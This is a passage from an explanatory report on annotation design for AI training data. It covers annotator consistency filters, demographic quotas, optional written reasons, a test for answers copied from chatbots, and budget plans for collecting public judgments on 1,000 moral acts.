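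The two filters often flagged different people. In the larger collection, 35–40% of the annotators flagged by at least one filter were flagged by both, depending on the AI model. If each filter had flagged a random half of the annotators, the figure would be about 33%. A developer who needs to know whether people are consistent should therefore pay for real repeats.

### Quotas, written reasons and AI use

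Coyne thinks concerns about representation are misplaced when annotators extend the developer's judgment. Röttger and colleagues still recommend a diverse team for applying rules, because annotators fill gaps in the guidelines with their own views. A team that is diverse but doesn't match the census is consistent with both positions. A developer who wants to study public opinion needs quotas and usually reweighting too.

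The usual three labels per item are far too few to capture a representative spread of opinion. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Eckman and colleagues describe a method for smaller numbers of annotators that copies labels from the underrepresented group. If an item has six labels from one group and three from another, the method counts the three twice. This restores the balance but adds no information, and it doubles the weight of any careless answer among the three. Another option is to estimate each group's opinions from many items together and combine the estimates, weighted by population share.

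Written reasons can show that an annotator misread a question or judged something the developer hadn't considered. For *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people recruited through Prolific rated the safety of AI-generated images and could add comments. In 5,372 comments, they mentioned distorted faces, poor image quality and fear, none of which the rating categories covered. One person found red paint disturbing because it looked like blood.

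A third of the annotators wrote no comments, while 14% commented on more than 20 images each. A developer who relied on optional comments would therefore hear mostly from people who like to write. Requiring reasons for every item is expensive and tempts annotators to use a chatbot. Requiring a one-sentence reason for a random sample of items makes more sense.

Reading the reasons automatically is also difficult. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Reddit posts that trained people had coded for moral concerns. On a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 0.54 out of 1 for recognising concerns about care and 0.24 for concerns about purity.

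Attention checks and agreement scores don't catch answers copied from a chatbot, so developers need a separate test. They could put the items to popular chatbots beforehand and find 20 on which a chatbot takes a side that only 30% of people share. To learn what people say without a chatbot, they would need a small supervised sample. An honest annotator would match the chatbot on about six of the 20 items. If the answers were independent, the chance of matching 15 or more would be about four in 100,000. A person with a coherent minority outlook might still share many of the chatbot's verdicts, so a high score should lead to a review rather than automatic dismissal.

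### A design for 1,000 moral items

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 judgments and wants to know what the public thinks of 1,000 acts. As in the ETHICS example, 95% of people agree on each of 700 acts, and the public splits 60 to 40 on each of the other 300. The developer recruits 100 people using demographic quotas, and each gives about 100 judgments. The table compares four ways to spend the budget, with a coin flip settling any ties.

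| Plan | People per contested act | Repeated judgments | Chance that the majority on a 60–40 act matches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people judge each act once | 10 | 0 | 73% |
| Nine people per act, 500 repeats, 500 gold questions | 9 | 500 | 73% |
| Five people judge each act twice | 5 | 5,000 | 70% |
| Five people per act, nine more where they disagree, 500 repeats, 500 gold questions | Usually 14 | 500 | 77% |

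Going from ten people to nine doesn't make the majority verdict less accurate, because the tenth vote turns as many correct majorities into ties as incorrect ones. The developer can therefore replace the tenth judgment with repeats and gold questions at almost no loss of accuracy. Repeating every question would be wasteful, because a second answer from the same person provides less information about the public's views than an answer from someone new. The 70% figure assumes that people give their usual answer 86% of the time, as in the kidney studies.

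The fourth plan makes the best use of the money. The first five people will agree on about 568 acts, which leaves 432 for another nine people to judge. About 26 contested acts will look unanimous by chance, so the developer should record each unanimous result as five matching votes, not as a certainty. This plan keeps disputed acts in the dataset and collects more judgments on them, whereas an agreement filter would discard them.

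The repeats belong on the disputed acts, in a session at least a week later, because people rarely change their answers to easy ones. If people contradict themselves 24% of the time, 500 repeats will measure that rate to within about four percentage points. The developer can then estimate how many people usually favor an answer:

usual share = (recorded share − (1 − *s*)) / (2*s* − 1),

where *s* is response stability. With a stability of 86%, a recorded share of 60% becomes 64%, and the reward gap rises from 0.41 to 0.57. This correction assumes that people on both sides are equally stable. It also avoids giving less weight to individuals who waver, which could favor whichever side has firmer supporters.

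Each person answers five gold questions with obvious answers, some "wrong" and some "acceptable", and two attention checks at the start. Shuffling the acts separately for each person lets the developer measure the effect of experience at no extra cost, by comparing everyone's first 20 verdicts with their last 20. With about 2,000 judgments in each set, a shift of three percentage points would probably be visible.

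Even the fourth plan leaves a margin of error of about 26 points on a single contested act. That may be acceptable for training a reward model, which learns from many similar cases, but it is too wide for a test set. If the same 100 people all judged the same 100 acts instead, the margin would narrow to about 10 points. The developer could also compare groups on each act, though with 50 people in each of two groups, they could detect a 30-point gap but would often miss a 10-point one.
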